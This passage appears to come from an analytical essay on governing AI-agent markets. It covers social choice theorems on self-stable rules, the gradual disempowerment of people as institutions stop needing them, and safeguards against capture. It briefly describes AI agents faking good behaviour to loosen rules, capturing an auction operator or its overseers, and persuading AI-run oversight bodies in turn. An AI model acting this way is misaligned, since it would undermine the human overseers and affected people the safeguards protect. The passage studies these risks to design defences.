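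The example shows why this condition is strict. A vote between two rules is a vote between the two schedules they would produce. Q beat P when all five schedules were available but lost to P when they were the only two. To survive every such vote, a rule must give a result that doesn't depend on which losing options are available. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that, among rules of this kind, only dictatorships always meet this requirement.

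Koray's theorem shows that dictatorship is the only rule of this kind guaranteed to survive a vote on which rule to use, but this doesn't mean that agents will vote for a dictator. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, with nineteen voters, four common voting rules would each pick a different winner, and each would choose itself over the other three. The voters would keep whichever rule they started with, so whoever picks the first rule has an advantage.

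The theorem also assumes that participants care only about the decision in front of them, and it requires a rule to choose itself over absurd rivals that no society would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore add a constitution that bans inefficient rules, meaning those that may pick an option when another would be better for everyone. Even with this ban, a rule that has to choose itself over a wide enough range of the remaining rivals must be either a dictatorship or a rule that gives one fixed participant the worst of the efficient options.

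Constitutions often make amendments harder to pass than ordinary decisions. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution self-stable if the society would not vote, under the constitution's own rules, to change it. They prove that self-stable constitutions always exist, but that for many societies every such constitution uses different voting rules for amendments and ordinary decisions. If 60 of 100 agents wanted to take away the other 40 agents' votes, they could do so by simple majority, but not if amendments needed 67 votes. The higher threshold would also let 34 agents block a correction that everyone else wanted.

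### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control of the rules without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Competition pushes institutions to use AI in these roles, and as it takes over, they lose a reason to look after people's interests. Votes and legal rights may remain, but they become less effective because people can no longer back them up by withholding their work. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when firms that rely on AI grow richer and use their wealth to influence governments.

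The auction operator could drift in this way too. Suppose automated firms pay 95 per cent of its fees, while clinics and other small users pay the rest. Each time the operator revises the rules, it has a reason to suit the firms, and it may sincerely see this as good service. After many small revisions, the auction might work very well for the firms and badly for patients, even if nobody took a bribe.

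One objection to the argument is that people can have political power without working. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies, and Norway stayed democratic after it discovered oil. These cases show that strong institutions can outlast a government's economic dependence on its citizens, at least for a while. But some other oil-rich states that hardly need their citizens' taxes have ignored what those citizens want. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needed its people to run the country. We don't know what happens when almost nobody's work is needed, because no society has been in that position.

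Another reply is that people will own the AI systems and therefore the agents' wealth. This helps only people who own enough, and a captured government could change the rules of ownership. Owners who restrain their agents for the public good may also lose business to owners who don't.

The most promising reply is that AI could help people defend their interests. Each of the 10,000 users in the capture example loses too little to pay attention, but a user's agent could check every proposed rule change for almost nothing and pool money with other users' agents to oppose the harmful ones. Together, the users would be willing to spend up to 200,000 to stop a change worth 100,000 to the other side. But the agents would have to be loyal to their users, which incentive-compatible auction rules don't guarantee.

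### What the safeguards cost

The simplest protection is to publish the rules and keep them fixed. The governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues stays fixed while the agents interact, and a permanent log records every sanction, so the operator can't quietly change the rules or hide a decision. Agents also can't get fixed rules loosened by faking good behaviour. But fixed rules can't be corrected either. If a fine of 25 deters agents that gain 10 by cheating, and a new model finds a way to gain 40, the fine no longer deters cheating. A designer could allow changes but delay them so that others have time to object, though every newly discovered loophole would then stay open during the delay.

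Separating powers makes capture harder. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that different bodies write the rules for AI agents, carry out the tasks and judge the results. He claims that keeping overseers structurally separate from those they oversee prevents capture. His working paper has not been peer reviewed, comes from a foundation that develops the technology it recommends, and illustrates the idea with a hypothetical design but does not test it.

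The capture example suggests the claim is too strong. If agents had to win over three bodies at 20,000 each, they would pay 60,000 for a change worth 100,000 to them. If all three bodies relied on the same AI model, an argument that persuaded one might persuade the others at no extra cost. Using different models, or people, would make this harder, but the bodies would disagree more often and take longer to act.

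Appeals give agents and their operators a way to challenge a biased enforcer. Törnberg wants decision-makers to record their reasons and independent reviewers to be able to overturn their decisions. He notes that giving authority to evaluators with a good record can concentrate power among those already established, and that appeals may repeat the original bias unless the reviewers are really independent. Appeals are also easy to abuse, since an agent can write one in seconds that takes a person an hour to read. A deposit that the agent loses if its appeal fails would discourage this, but also discourage poorer participants with good cases.

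Törnberg wants the people who set the agents' purposes to answer to everyone affected by their decisions, because experiments can test whether agents pursue an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate. Marwala proposes more specifically that any market operating across a country or continent undergo a stress test before it opens and have a named regulator with the power to withdraw it. Agents that captured the market's operator would still have to get past the regulator. But human overseers decide slowly, can be bribed or persuaded, and may depend on AI systems to monitor the agents.

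A regulator can use its power to close a market only if people can manage without that market. If a hospital can get computing time to analyse its scans only through the auction, closing the auction would stop the analysis. The regulator could require the data centre to set aside some computing time for a human administrator to allocate. In normal times, some of that time would go to less valuable jobs than it would under the auction.
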